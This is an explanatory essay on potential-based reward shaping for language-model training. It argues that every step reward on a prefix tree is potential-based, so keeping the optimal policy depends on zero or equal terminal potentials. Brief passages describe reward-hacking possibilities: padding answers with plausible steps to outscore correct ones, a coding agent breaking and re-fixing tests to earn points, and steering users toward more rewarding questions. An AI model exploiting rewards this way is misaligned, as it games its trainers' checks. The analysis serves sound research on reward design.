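# Why every step reward is potential-based when a language model writes text, and what then decides whether the best policy changes

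## Background: text generation as a sequence of decisions, and reward shaping

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a reward, which is a number for how well it did, and shifts towards the actions that bring higher numbers. Reward shaping means adding further rewards along the way to guide the program before it reaches its goal. Developers of large language models use both. Once a model has learned to predict text, they have it write answers to, say, mathematics problems, and reward the correct ones. Some of them also reward individual steps of the reasoning. Any added reward may change what the program ends up doing. However, a theorem from 1999 identifies a form of added reward that never changes which behaviour is best, and several writers on language models have used it to justify rewarding steps.

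### Writing as a series of decisions

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary from the text so far. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Reinforcement learning usually describes such a process as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each state, a rule for which state follows an action, and a reward for each move. "Markov" means that what happens next is assumed to depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

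Text generation fits this scheme closely. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, Han and Hu (2026) define the state as the prefix, h, which is the prompt x plus everything the model has written so far. The action is the next token, and the transition appends it deterministically. A special end-of-sequence token closes the answer. The finished answer, y, is an absorbing state, meaning that nothing follows it and no further reward arrives. A cap on length ensures that every answer ends. The action does not have to be a single token. In *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) treat a whole line of reasoning as one action.

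One feature of this process sets it apart from most textbook examples. A driver can reach the same street corner by many routes, and can come back to it. A prefix contains its own past, so there is only one way to arrive at it: from the same text without its last token. Nor can a prefix ever recur, since each action makes the text longer. The prefixes that can follow a prompt therefore form a tree, the prefix tree, with the prompt at the root and the finished answers as leaves. (This holds for a model that writes alone. When a model browses the web or runs code, the replies it gets back also enter the state, and Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, treats the transitions there as random.)

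The policy gives each action a probability in each state; here the language model is the policy. An episode runs from the prompt to the end of the answer, and the return is the sum of all rewards in it. Many reinforcement learning problems also have a discount factor γ, a number up to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that comes three steps late counts as 0.729. Han and Hu use γ = 1 for text, so rewards are not discounted.

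A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. The only randomness in text generation comes from the policy's own choices, so for each prompt an optimal policy puts all its probability on the finished answers with the highest return. When several answers tie for the highest return, any mixture of them is equally good, so there is usually more than one optimal policy. Trainers often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, as *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) does in its objective. The penalty changes the problem and its optima. Here, "optimal" refers to expected return alone, without this penalty.

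### One score at the end, or one for every step

The simplest reward for an answer is the outcome reward, R, which is a single score for the finished text, such as 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For mathematics and code, a program can check this automatically. But a single score gives little information about the thousands of choices that produced the text. Zhang estimates about 500 tokens of reasoning for an easy school problem, while DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, averages about 23,000 on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Some common training methods give every token in an answer the same credit, so they reinforce a decisive idea and a pointless detour equally when both appear in the same correct solution.

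The problem is worse when the model almost never succeeds, because an answer that never appears in training never earns a reward for the model to learn from. Clay and colleagues trained several models to produce one film quotation, rewarding them only for the exact words. A model that initially produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably, after some 40 training steps without progress. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. The two models differ in more than their starting rate, so this comparison is weak evidence on its own, but training also failed when the experimenters had first deliberately lowered the quotation's probability to nearly zero.

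This is the reason for the step reward, F, a score for adding one token or one reasoning step to a prefix. It usually comes from a process reward model, which scores the intermediate steps of an answer. In their mathematics experiment, Clay and colleagues had a language model judge answers to a single competition problem and give partial credit for any of five components of the correct solution. They conclude that a sufficiently dense and correct reward can teach a model behaviour to which it previously gave almost no probability. Both density and correctness matter, and correctness is hard to achieve outside an experiment with one known problem.

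The step rewards over a complete answer y sum to a total bonus, B(y). The trainer multiplies the step rewards by a bonus weight α and adds them to the outcome reward, R(y). Without discounting, the return of the answer is R(y) + αB(y), and the model learns to maximise that sum.

### The bicycle that went in circles

The best-known warning about reward shaping comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. Balancing was hard and the goal was far away, so they rewarded the agent for riding towards it. They did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

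*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), illustrates the fault with a small example. An agent moves along a row of four positions with a goal at the far end. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, and the final move to the goal gives 100. Suppose we add a bonus of 3 for each move forward between positions. A step forward then gives −1 + 3 = 2 and a step back gives −1, so the pair gives a total of 1, compared with −2 before the bonus. The agent can repeat the pair indefinitely, and with no discounting the total reward grows without limit, so the agent does better to move back and forth than to reach the goal.

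The fix is to subtract the bonus when the agent moves backward. Suppose the four positions have the values 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the change in value is added to the reward for each move. Every forward move still earns the extra 3, but a backward move now loses 3 in addition to the usual −1. Moving forward and then back gives a total of 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without the bonus.

### The theorem of 1999

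Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general result. Attach a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state s. For each move from a state s to a next state s′, add the reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

A reward of this form is potential-based. The theorem states that adding it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, a property called policy invariance. This holds for any function Φ of the state. A good Φ, such as an estimate of the return the agent can still expect, makes learning easier, and a poor one may slow it down.

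The core of the proof is a sum in which neighbouring terms cancel. Take an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, and write F₁ for the added reward on the first move, F₂ for the second, and so on. The discounted total of the added rewards is

F₁ + γF₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Fₙ

= [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

= γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and leave γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The term −Φ(s₀) depends only on the starting state, which no policy can affect, so it shifts every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. If γⁿΦ(sₙ) is zero, the proof is complete.

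The proof needs the last term to vanish, and the form of F does not guarantee this. In a process that never ends, discounting makes the term vanish if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because γⁿ goes to zero as n grows. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that some or even all moves around a loop may still earn a positive added reward, but the added rewards over the whole run come to the same constant for every policy, so circling does not increase their total.

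If an episode stops after finitely many steps, the designer has to set the potential of the last state to zero explicitly. In Klassen's account of the undiscounted case, all episodes end in a single absorbing state whose potential is zero. *TACO* (2026), a method for training language models to use tools, likewise assumes "Φ(terminal) = 0" in its version of the theorem. Without this condition, the added rewards amount to a reward for ending in one state rather than another. For example, in the derivation in *PhysEDA* (2026), on the layout of computer chips, every episode starts with the same empty layout, so after terms cancel, the correction depends only on the final layout.

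Ng and colleagues proved their result with the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the value of the best continuation. Adding F lowers the value of every action available in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action in s is still the best. This version of the proof also needs the end condition, because the value of the absorbing state must remain zero after F is added.

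The theorem also has a converse. Any added reward that is not potential-based may make a suboptimal policy come out best, unless we assume more about the decision process. We can assume much more for text, because its transitions are fixed and loop-free.

### A guarantee that seems to cover everything

When applied to language models, the theorem seems to justify process reward models. A process reward model rewards progress, as a potential difference does, and the theorem guarantees that adding potential differences to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, uses this argument to conclude that process reward models are a principled choice.

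When a language model writes text, every prefix has exactly one history. One can add up the step rewards along that history and use the running total as a potential, so every step reward can be written as γΦ(next prefix) − Φ(current prefix). This form alone therefore can't guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines two token-level rewards as equivalent if they differ by Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) for some potential, and cites the 1999 theorem for the claim that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy. The definition puts no condition on the end of the answer, so read literally, it makes a reward for correct answers equivalent to a reward for wrong ones. The paper's own derivation avoids this problem because its potential is the value of the best continuation, which is zero once the answer is complete.

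The gap can have consequences. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026)

 is a case in point. The method adds a score for the quality of the reasoning to the reward for a correct answer, and the appendix of *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* presents a proof of policy invariance. Yet the cancelling sum in that same appendix leaves a term standing, namely the quality score of the finished answer, which the model receives whenever the answer is correct. Under the outcome reward alone all correct answers tie. With the extra term, only those with the highest combined score are still optimal. A correct answer still wins, which may be all the designers wanted, but the set of optimal policies has changed.

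Other step rewards can make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one. Suppose a grader gives one point for each plausible-looking step, and the outcome reward adds one point for a correct result. A correct answer in three steps earns 4 points, while a wrong answer with ten plausible steps earns 10, so the best policy is to write the wrong one. The model can't return to an earlier state to collect more reward, as the bicycle agent did by riding in circles, because no prefix ever repeats. But it can get a similar effect by padding its answer. Forbes and colleagues looked for such reversals in a public dataset of reasoning with a label on every step. They found that counting the step rewards moved some correct answers out of first place and some wrong answers into it. Those step rewards, like all others on a prefix tree, are differences of potentials.

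## How any step reward becomes a difference of potentials

Any step reward on a prefix tree has a potential, and finding it takes only addition. Write F(h, a) for the score the model earns when it adds the token or step a to the prefix h, and h + a for the longer prefix that results. The scores may come from a careful grader, a careless one or a table of random numbers, so long as the same addition to the same prefix always earns the same score. Set the potential of the prompt x to zero and keep a running total from there:

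Φ(x) = 0

Φ(h + a) = Φ(h) + F(h, a)

The potential of a prefix is then the sum of everything the model earned on the way to it. Moving Φ(h) to the other side gives F(h, a) = Φ(h + a) − Φ(h), which is the form in the 1999 theorem with γ = 1. (With a smaller γ a potential also exists, but its values are different.)

Each nonempty prefix adds one token to exactly one shorter prefix, so there is only one way to reach it and only one possible running total of rewards at that point. That total is the prefix's potential, whether or not the rewards are sensible. If the model earns a point for every token, the potential is the number of tokens so far. If it earns a point for every "therefore", the potential is the number of times the word has appeared.

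The potential is also unique, apart from a constant. Suppose Ψ is another potential for the same step reward. Both Ψ and Φ must change by F(h, a) when the model adds a to h, so Ψ − Φ has the same value at every prefix that begins with the prompt x. Choosing Φ(x) = 0 fixes the constant, and the step rewards then determine the potential of every other prefix, including the finished answers.

For a finished answer y, the running total is the total bonus, so

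B(y) = Φ(y) − Φ(x),

and with Φ(x) = 0 the potential of a finished answer simply equals its total bonus. A bonus weight α multiplies both sides and changes nothing in the argument.

Designers usually start with a scorer and derive the step rewards from it. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, a scorer rates partial answers, the bare question scores zero, and each step earns the change in score. We can also start with any step reward and use its running total as the scorer, since the total changes at each step by exactly that step's reward. So we learn nothing about a step reward from knowing that it equals the change in some score, unless we know more about the score.

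### A tree with four finished answers

Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 6 and the model writes one line of reasoning at a time. It can split the problem in two ways, A and B, and finish in four ways. The answers A1 and C1 are correct, and A2 and D1 are wrong. The illustrative scores come from an imagined grader that judges each line by how good it looks.

| Prefix | Extends | Newest line | Step reward | Potential |
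|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | – | What is 17 × 6? | – | 0 |
| A | x | 10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 = 42 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A1 (correct) | A | The sum is 102 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| A2 (wrong) | A | The sum is 92 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| B | x | 17 × 6 = 20 × 6 − 3 × 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | B | 20 × 6 = 120 and 3 × 6 = 18 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| C1 (correct) | C | 120 − 18 = 102 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| D | C | Checking again, 3 × 6 = 16 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
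| D1 (wrong) | D | 120 − 16 = 104 | 0.9 | 3.0 |

Each text's potential is the potential of the prefix it extends plus the reward for the new step. For D1, the rewards add up to 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 3.0. Subtracting the prefix's potential recovers the step reward, so the step from C to D earns 2.1 − 1.3 = 0.8. The total bonuses are 0.9 for A1, 0.7 for A2, 1.9 for C1 and 3.0 for D1. The grader gives the bogus check in D a high reward, and D1, the answer that contains it, has the largest total.

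This always works because each step gives one equation and introduces one new prefix, whose potential can be chosen to satisfy that equation. The tree has eight steps and nine prefixes, so there are eight equations in nine unknowns. A larger tree adds equations and unknowns at the same rate, so no set of scores leads to a contradiction.

In *On-line Learning in Tree MDPs by Treating Policies as Bandit Arms*, Shah, Anandanarayanan and colleagues (2026) study decision processes of this shape, such as the one faced by a card player who remembers the whole game and whose opponent always plays by the same strategy. For every state, they define the return along the only path that leads to it. Without discounting, and counting only the step rewards, that return is the running total Φ. They prove that a policy's value is the sum of the returns at the terminal states, each weighted by the probability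 of reaching that state.

The same calculation works when the randomness comes from the model's own sampling. If the model picks each branch with equal probability wherever the tree splits, it reaches each of the four answers with probability ¼, and its expected total bonus is (0.9 + 0.7 + 1.9 + 3.0) / 4 = 1.625. The sum does not include the potentials of A, B, C and D.

### Where two routes meet

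Four of the same scores can also be assigned to the moves on a two-by-two board, where a piece has to get from the top left corner to the bottom right. Moving right and then down earns 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, while moving down and then right earns 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. Both routes end on the same square, so using the running total as the potential would give that square two different values. No other Φ works either, because the difference in potential between the start and the finish is a single number, and it would have to equal both 0.9 and 1.3.

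This board has four squares and four moves, so it gives one more equation than a tree with four squares would. On a chessboard where a piece moves only right or down, there are 64 squares and 112 moves. A potential exists only if the step rewards satisfy 49 separate conditions, one for each block of four neighbouring squares. When they do, all 3,432 routes from the top-left corner to the bottom-right give the same total reward. Scores that a grader assigns without regard to these conditions will almost never meet them.

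Without discounting, a step reward is a difference of potentials exactly when all routes from the start to any given state have the same total reward. That total is then the state's potential. If two routes to a state have different totals, no potential exists, because the differences along any route cancel to leave only the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. The rewards around a loop must also sum to zero, since going round the loop ends in the same state as not going round it. The reward that made the bicycle go in circles broke this condition.

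A process without loops can still lack a potential, because different routes may lead to the same state. On the chessboard, a piece can never return to a square, but it can reach the same square by different routes. *From r to Q* proves that step rewards for a language model correspond one to one with the values of actions under the best policy, when the model is penalized for drifting from a reference model. The proof works backwards from the finished answers and requires that the process never return to an earlier state. The paper then extends the result to diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in stages. There the state consists of the user's request, the current image and the stage number. The stage number rules out loops, but two different earlier images can lead to the same current image. The correspondence with action values still holds in that case, but the running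 total of rewards can depend on the route, so it can't serve as a potential.

### Gradient, curl and a test that everything passes

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) describes potentials in the language of vector calculus. States are points, and possible moves are arrows between them. A potential assigns a number to each point, and a reward assigns a number to each arrow. The gradient of a potential Φ assigns γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the arrow from s to s′, so a potential-based reward is the gradient of a potential. The term "potential" comes from physics, where the work needed to lift an object against gravity depends on the two heights and not on the path between them.

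One can test whether a reward is a gradient by comparing routes. A diamond is a pair of two-move routes with the same start and end. The curl of a reward on a diamond is the return along one route minus the return along the other. On the four-square board, the curl is 0.9 − 1.3 = −0.4. A gradient has zero curl on every diamond, so the board's reward has no potential.

Jenner and colleagues also define a test for longer routes. A reward is finitely conservative if any two finite routes with the same start, the same end and the same number of moves give the same return. The number of moves must match because discounting multiplies the last potential in the cancelling sum by a factor of γ for every move, so even a true gradient can give different returns on a short route and a long one.

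Without discounting, comparing only routes of equal length misses some faulty rewards. In Klassen's row of positions, the agent gets a bonus of 3 for each move forward and no deduction for moving back. Two routes of equal length between the same positions must contain the same number of forward moves, so they earn the same bonus and the comparison finds no fault. But no potential can exist, because a step forward and a step back earn 3 and return the agent to where it began. The comparison detects the fault if the agent can also wait in place for no bonus, because waiting for two moves earns 0 while going forward and back earns 3. In the discounted case, Jenner and colleagues' proof that a finitely conservative reward is a gradient likewise assumes a starting state in which the agent can wait.

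The test fails more simply on a prefix tree, because every reward passes it. Only one route leads from a prefix to any longer prefix that extends it, so comparing two routes with the same start and end means comparing a route with itself, and the difference is zero whatever the scores are. The curl is zero everywhere for the same reason. Jenner and colleagues prove that zero curl guarantees a stronger property, one that protects optimal policies, but only on graphs where any two moves out of the same state can lead to a common state one move later. A prefix tree doesn't meet this condition, because two different moves from the same prefix never lead to a common state.

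They give an example with the same weakness. The states are the integers, and an agent that starts at 0 goes either up through 1, 2, 3 and so on, or down through −1, −2, −3 and so on, and never turns back. At most one path connects any two integers, so every reward is finitely conservative and is also the gradient of some potential.

A reward can be a gradient and still change the optimal policy. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each move up and nothing for each move down. With γ = 0.9, going up forever earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while going down forever earns 0. If the two directions were equally good before this reward was added, going up is now the only optimal choice. The reward is still a gradient, but with Φ(0) = 0, its potential grows without bound on the way up, and the last term of the cancelling sum approaches 10 rather than 0. Jenner and colleagues conclude that finite conservativeness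 can be an unhelpful condition for reinforcement learning, and for most of the paper they use a stricter one that compares whole infinite runs. A prefix tree resembles their example, except that it has many more forks and every branch ends.

One can also build a potential from future rewards instead of past ones. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) does this for discounted rewards by setting the potential of a state to minus the added reward that the agent will still collect from there. This gives a definite number only if every continuation from the state collects the same amount. In the tree above it fails at A, where the model can still collect 0.4 by writing A1 or 0.2 by writing A2. The running total is defined at every prefix because only one sequence of steps leads there, so it works for many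 rewards that the forward-looking construction excludes.

### What has to be in the state

Everything so far relies on each state having a single history. *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* (Siboni, 2026) calls such a process history-injective. The paper uses this property for a different purpose, to correct an error that arises when a training algorithm reuses old samples, but it also shows that whether the property holds depends on what the state records. A language model that conditions on the prompt and all the tokens so far meets the requirement automatically.

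A step can be longer than one token. If each step is a line of text, we can ignore the prefixes that end in the middle of a line, and the remaining prefixes still form a tree. We can treat the reward for a line as a reward on its last token, so the potentials at the line ends do not change. If the same text could be divided into steps in more than one way, such as one long step or two short ones, the state must also record where the steps end.

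A step reward is still a difference of potentials when chance affects what happens, provided the transcript contains the results. Suppose a model runs a program that sometimes times out. After the same command, one transcript continues with the program's output and another with an error message, so they are two different states that extend the same earlier transcript. Siboni includes such tool outputs in his definition, and Shah and colleagues allow random transitions in their trees. The step reward can also depend on the result. If the model receives 0.3 for a command that succeeds and nothing for one that times out, each transcript's running total includes the reward for its own result.

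However, each step's score must be fixed when the step is taken. A grader who reads the complete answer before scoring its steps might give line A 0.5 when A1 follows and 0.1 when A2 follows. Then the step from x to A has no single score, and the running total at A is undefined. The trainer can still give the whole total on the last step, when the full answer is known. This is an ordinary step reward with the same total for each answer, but the earlier steps no longer receive any reward.

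Different histories can merge into one state when the state leaves something out. For example, long-running agents may replace a transcript with a summary to save space. If the summary keeps only the latest result, the answers A1 and C1 both become "102", and that one state would need two different potentials, 0.9 and 1.9. A more detailed summary makes this rarer, but two different transcripts can still produce the same summary.

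A truncated context has a similar effect and can even bring loops back, because the part of the text that the model sees can repeat even though the complete text never does. If a model sees only its last 1,000 tokens and has just written "very" 1,000 times, writing "very" again drops the oldest one and leaves the context unchanged. If that token earns 0.1, the potential would have to satisfy Φ(s) = Φ(s) + 0.1, which is impossible.

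Different sequences of actions lead to the same state most easily outside text. Siboni's standard example is a robot arm, which can reach the same position by many different movements. In scheduling, assigning job A and then job B to two free machines can give the same partial schedule as assigning B and then A. A designer can restore the tree by fixing the order in which the machines receive their jobs, so that only one sequence of decisions produces each schedule. This changes the actions available at each point, even if the finished schedules are the same.

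A coding agent's state can naturally be described as either the contents of its files or its full transcript. Suppose the agent earns 1 point whenever it makes a failing test pass and loses nothing when it breaks a test. If the state is the contents of the files, this reward has no potential, because the agent can break a test, undo the change and finish with the original files and an extra point. Deducting a point for every broken test would give the reward a potential, which would be the number of passing tests. If the state is the full transcript, even the original reward has a potential, which is the number of repairs so far, but the agent still has just as much reason to break and repair tests.

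Any process becomes a tree in this way once the state includes its complete history. The bicycle reward had no potential that depended only on the bicycle's position, but the reward collected so far is a potential that depends on the whole ride. The potential form can therefore exclude a reward only if the designer treats different histories as the same state. *Agentic In-Context Learning (2026)* also defines potentials on an agent's interaction histories, but it requires the potential to be zero at the end, and the reward collected so far generally isn't.

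Different token sequences can produce the same visible text. A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, may allow a model to produce "unlock" as one token or as "un" followed by "lock". These are different prefixes, and they end in different leaves even if everything after them is identical. With a bonus of 0.1 per token, the first earns 0.1 and the second earns 0.2. A potential defined on token sequences can account for both bonuses, but one defined on the visible text cannot. A checker that reads only the visible text gives the two finished answers the same outcome reward, although their total bonuses differ.

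There is a similar choice for the absorbing state at the end of an answer. Each finished answer can have its own, which keeps the tree a tree, or all answers can share one. If they share one, the four branches of the example meet there with totals of 0.9, 0.7, 1.9 and 3.0, so no single number can be the potential of that state.

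## The end of the answer: why terminal potentials must be zero or equal

A step reward on a prefix tree can change the best policy, even though every such reward has the form that the 1999 theorem requires. In the 17 × 6 example with a bonus weight of 1, the correct answer C1 returns 1 + 1.9 = 2.9 and the wrong answer D1 returns 0 + 3.0 = 3.0, so the only optimal policy is to write D1. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee that the best policies stay the same depends on an assumption about how episodes end, and a tree whose leaves each keep their own potential does not meet that assumption.

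When each finished answer y is a separate end state, Φ(y) can be any number, so any set of total bonuses can be written in potential-based form, including totals that favour wrong answers. Every step reward then counts as potential-based, so being potential-based doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

If every finished answer leads to a shared end state through one further move that earns nothing, a potential exists only when all the answers have the same total. The grader's totals differ, so its step reward is no longer potential-based and the theorem does not apply to it. If every total were 2, a potential would exist, and the bonus would add 2 to every answer without changing their ranking.

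The shared end state usually has a potential of zero. Without discounting, the choice of zero is only a convention, because adding the same number to every potential leaves all the differences unchanged. A designer with one end state can therefore always shift its potential to zero. But if there are four end states with potentials of 0.9, 0.7, 1.9 and 3.0, no single shift brings all of them to zero.

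### The absorbing state in the original theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell used the shared end state for undiscounted problems. As Klassen explains, every policy must reach this state with probability 1 from any starting point, and the added reward needs to be a difference of potentials only for moves out of the other states. The end state's potential is assumed to be zero in a corollary, which shows that each state's new value is its old value minus its potential.

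When every run ends at the same goal, the goal's potential doesn't need to be zero. In Klassen's example, four positions in a row have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has a potential of 9, so the last move earns no bonus. Subtracting 9 from all five potentials would set the goal's potential to zero without changing any of the rewards.

Many practical programs stop an episode when the agent reaches any one of several goals or when time runs out, and the designer's potential function gives each of these end states whatever number its formula produces. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) criticizes the 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues for dealing with the wrong quantity here. The 1999 paper left the added reward undefined for moves out of a goal state, which is reasonable because the agent never makes them. But the potential of a goal state also enters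 the reward for the move into it, which the agent does make.

### Two goals and a misleading potential

In Grześ's example, an agent makes a single decision from a state with potential 0. One action leads to a goal with reward 0 and potential 1,000, and another leads to a goal with reward 100 and potential 10. The second goal is better, but after shaping, the first action earns 1,000γ and the second earns 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the worse goal whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Without discounting, the first action earns 1,000 and the second earns 110. These potentials are extreme, but for any fixed γ above zero, some potentials reverse the choice.

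The cause is the last term of the cancelling sum, γⁿΦ(sₙ), whose size depends on where the agent's actions end the episode. Grześ shows that this term can also add equilibria to games between several agents. In a two-move game whose end states give rewards of 10, −10 and 9, a large enough potential on the −10 state creates a new equilibrium there, where neither agent gains by changing only its own strategy.

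Paying no bonus on the last move fails because the difference in potential may already have arisen one move earlier. The 2017 paper gives this explanation, though Grześ himself had proposed the method in his 2010 doctoral thesis. In the running tree, dropping the grader's score for the last line leaves bonuses of 0.5 for A1 and A2, 1.3 for C1 and 2.1 for D1. The wrong answer D1 still has the largest bonus, and the two correct answers still get different bonuses.

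The solution is to set the last state's potential to zero and compute the last reward from the formula as usual. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the intuition. The formula adds a state's potential when the agent arrives and subtracts it on the next move. The final state has no next move, so its potential would never be subtracted and must be zero. In the two-goal example, both final moves then earn a bonus of zero, and the better goal scores higher, 100 to 0.

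A designer can easily miss this requirement when the potential comes from a trained model. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* points out that training does not by itself make the potential zero at the end, so the designer has to impose it. A process reward model scores a complete answer as it scores any other text, and the training code has to override that score.

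### Taking the bonus back at the last step

In a prefix tree, setting the terminal potential to zero means that the last step, from a prefix h to a finished answer, earns 0 − Φ(h). If Φ(x) = 0, then Φ(h) is the total reward the model has earned so far, so the last step cancels that total.

| Finished answer | Bonus before the last step | Last reward from the grader | Last reward after the repair | New total |
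|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (correct) | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0 |
| A2 (wrong) | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| C1 (correct) | 1.3 | 0.6 | −1.3 | 0 |
| D1 (wrong) | 2.1 | 0.9 | −2.1 | 0 |

The returns are now 1 for A1 and C1 and 0 for A2 and D1, as they were under the outcome reward alone. The bonus weight no longer matters, since any multiple of zero is zero.

The repair discards the grader's score for the final line. A trainer who wants to keep it can treat the end-of-sequence token as a separate step, give the final line its usual score, and give that token a reward of minus the sum of all the line scores. The token's rewards are then −0.9, −0.7, −1.9 and −3.0, and every total is again zero.

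*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same fix for agents that receive bonuses for exploring, for example for visiting unfamiliar places. The paper observes that any reward is already a difference of potentials at every step except the last. This includes exploration bonuses, which can depend on the agent's whole history and so seemed unsuited to a theory built on potentials. The paper's method therefore gives the bonus as usual until the final step, then subtracts the accumulated amount, adjusted for discounting. The paper proves that this preserves the optimal policies if no bonus depends on actions the agent takes later. A grader who reads the complete answer before scoring its first line would break that condition.

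A bonus that the agent always has to give back is still meant to help during learning. Forbes and colleagues count the late deduction as an advantage, because the agent follows the bonuses at first and only gradually learns that the deduction cancels them.

However, when the bonuses are mostly positive, the final reward is very negative. An answer of 100 steps that earns 0.5 on each of the first 99 would lose 49.5 on the last. An agent may at first learn to avoid the end of an episode, even when the goal is there. The best policy doesn't change, and the agent should unlearn this mistake with enough training, but that may take a long time.

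The experiments of Forbes and colleagues support this. An agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid within 640 steps, with an exploration bonus for positions it had seldom visited. In two of the three settings, the agent with the plain repair, a deduction at the end of the episode, never learned the task. Its episodes still averaged about 635 steps, as did those of an agent with no bonus. The agent with the unrepaired bonus did learn, though it took a less direct route than necessary. In the setting with the largest bonus, it settled at about 62 steps, while a variant of the repair that also subtracts the average bonus from the earlier steps reached 51. The test is small, but it shows that a repair can leave the optimum unchanged and still not help an agent that never finds it.

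### Equal potentials other than zero

A nonzero terminal potential is also safe if every answer shares it. Suppose every finished answer in the running tree has a potential of 2. The last rewards become 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 for A1 and A2, 2 − 1.3 = 0.7 for C1, and 2 − 2.1 = −0.1 for D1. The step rewards for each answer add up to 2, so the returns are 3 for the two correct answers and 2 for the two wrong ones. The correct answers are still the best, by the same margin as before.

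Grześ proves a general version for undiscounted problems with several goals by treating the policy as a flow. One unit of probability enters at the start, divides wherever the policy divides it, and drains into the goals. When he adds up the shaping rewards over the whole flow, the potentials of all intermediate states cancel. What remains, with the starting potential at zero, is the potential of each goal multiplied by the share of the flow that reaches it:

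expected total bonus = Σ (probability of ending in g) × Φ(g), summed over the goals g.

The shares add up to 1, so if every goal has the same potential C, the sum is C whatever the policy does. If the potentials differ, the policy can raise the sum by sending more of the flow to the goals with higher potentials. Grześ concludes that a common constant is the only non-zero choice guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Unequal potentials may also leave it unchanged if the difference is too small to outweigh the original reward, but a designer who knows nothing about that reward can rely only on equal potentials.

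The constant may also differ from one prompt to another, because each prompt has its own tree and the model cannot choose which prompt it gets. If all the answers to one question end at 2 and all the answers to another end at −5, the first question is more rewarding, but the ranking of answers within each tree stays the same. A single end state gives the same totals if its potential is zero for both questions and the prompts have potentials of −2 and 5, since each total is 0 − Φ(x).

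In a conversation, however, the model's first answer may influence the user's next question. If it does, a constant that depends on that question would reward the model for steering the user towards questions with larger constants. The whole conversation is then one tree, with the opening message as its root, and every possible ending needs the same potential.

### Answers that run out of room

Trainers limit the number of tokens, so the software stops some answers before their natural end. The text at that point would otherwise have been an intermediate prefix, and a potential function will usually give it a non-zero value.

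Grześ's derivation covers this case. In the cancelling sum, the terminal state is the state in which the run stops, whether or not the designer considers it an end. Its potential must be zero in that run, but it can keep its usual potential in a run that continues past it.

Suppose the running example has a limit of two lines. The answers A1 and A2 fit, but an answer that starts with B has to stop at C, after 20 × 6 = 120 and 3 × 6 = 18, without a result. It has earned 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 in step rewards and gets no outcome reward. If the trainer has repaired only the finished answers, A1 returns 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1 and the unfinished answer returns 1.3, so the best policy is to start with B and reach the limit without a result. If the trainer repairs the unfinished answer too, the step from B to C earns −0.6 instead of 0.7, the unfinished answer returns 0, and A1 is best again.

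It is easy to code the half-finished repair by mistake, because the obvious trigger for the final subtraction is the end-of-sequence token, which a truncated answer never produces. It is safer to keep a running total and subtract it whenever generation stops, for any reason. This also works if the trainer raises the limit during training. The reward for a step to C is −0.6 under the old limit and +0.7 under the new one, but the rewards in each complete run still total zero.

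### Why some designers keep the end potentials

If all terminal potentials are zero, the total bonus is the same whether an answer ends well or badly. Suppose every sampled answer to a hard problem is wrong, but one only slips in the last line while another is nonsense throughout. Both get an outcome reward of 0 and a total bonus of 0, so their returns are identical. This may disappoint a designer who added step rewards to tell near misses from nonsense.

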